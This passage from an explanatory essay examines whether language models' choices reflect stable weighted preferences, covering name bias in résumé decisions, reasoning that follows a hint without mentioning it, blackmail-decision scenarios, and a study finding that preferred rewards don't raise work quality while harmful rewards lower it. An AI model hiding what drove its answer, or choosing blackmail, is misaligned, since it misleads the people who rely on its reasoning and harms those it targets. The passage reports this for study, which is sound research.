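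Factors that the written text didn't discuss also had much of their influence through that text. The researchers changed only the applicant's name, to suggest a Black woman or a White man. Models virtually never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason in such decisions, but differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the names' effect. This figure comes from a regression on the original texts, without new continuations, and the result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. It suggests that the names affected the decisions largely by changing what the model wrote about the applicants.

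Another experiment supports this interpretation. The researchers gave a different model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and collected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint and had the model continue from longer and longer pieces of this reasoning. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they kept more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. A model that prefers the first hotel on a list could similarly give that hotel a slightly better location score and then add up all the scores correctly. The calculation would determine the model's choice without revealing the effect of list order.

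A researcher could test whether a written sum affects the answer by changing one of its weights. The simplest way is to type in a new number, but this may underestimate the effect. In scenarios where a model decided whether to blackmail someone, Macar and colleagues found that sentences they inserted by hand changed the decision much less than sentences with a similar meaning that the model generated. A better test would be to let the model rewrite the calculation many times, then compare the answers that follow different weights. If the weights vary from one attempt to the next, an average over attempts may describe none of the calculations the model wrote.

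### From choosing to working

Even if a model's choices show stable preferences, those preferences may not affect what it does in other tasks. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries or adopting different policies. The researchers fitted a score to each outcome. The scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject.

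These scores are assigned to whole outcomes, so the 94.4% isn't evidence that the models add up weighted factors. We also don't know how hard the choices were to predict. Three of the four subjects involved numbers of lives saved, so a simple preference for larger numbers might explain part of the success.

The researchers then used the outcomes as rewards. They asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract or a report on a technical incident, or to translate a Chinese text. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund one of the outcomes if the work won a competition. This outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges, who didn't see the reward, compared the two pieces in both orders. If the preferences motivated the model, the piece with the preferred reward should have won more often.

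Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompts in other ways, to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could notice. The table shows how often the first version beat the second, leaving out ties.

| First version | Second version | Wins for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome as reward | Less preferred outcome as reward | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% |
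| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome as reward | No outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. The 95% interval for their win rate runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, which rules out a large effect but not a small one. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement, while urging the model to do its best produced a reliable improvement in 25 of them.

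The researchers tested several other explanations. The models had room to improve, since urging them easily beat the ordinary prompt, but the preferred rewards didn't improve on that prompt. Larger differences between the two outcomes' scores didn't produce larger effects. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

The models evidently responded to some consequences, since harmful outcomes lowered the quality of their work. Those outcomes appeared in the same kind of fictional competition, which weakens the objection that the models didn't believe a sponsor would really fund anything. The models may have learned in training to avoid helping with harmful causes, without learning to work harder for causes they would choose.

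*Alignment Revisited* (2025), by Gu, Wang and Han, compares the general principles that models state with their choices in concrete scenarios. A mismatch may arise because a scenario brings in considerations that the general question left out, much as the prompts about treats and practical purchases changed which product a model recommended. Zhou and Ackerman instead compare a model's choices with the quality of its work, and these may not match even if the model's choices agree perfectly with its stated principles. They also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences may predict behaviour better in tasks that also involve judging or recommending something.

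None of this refutes the claim that a model made the original choices by adding up weighted factors. It could do so whenever it has to choose and never use the total for anything else. Conversely, preferences that carried over to every task could still come from a process with many interactions between factors.

As with context, defenders of weighted summaries can reply that a summary only has to be valid for the task it was fitted on. A company that wants to predict or influence its agent's hotel bookings doesn't need to know whether the agent would write a better essay for the sake of a cheap room. But weights from bookings can support only the claim that the agent usually books cheaper hotels, other things being equal. To conclude that the agent wants its customers to save money, the company would have to test separately whether it also looks harder for discounts or warns customers about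 hidden fees.
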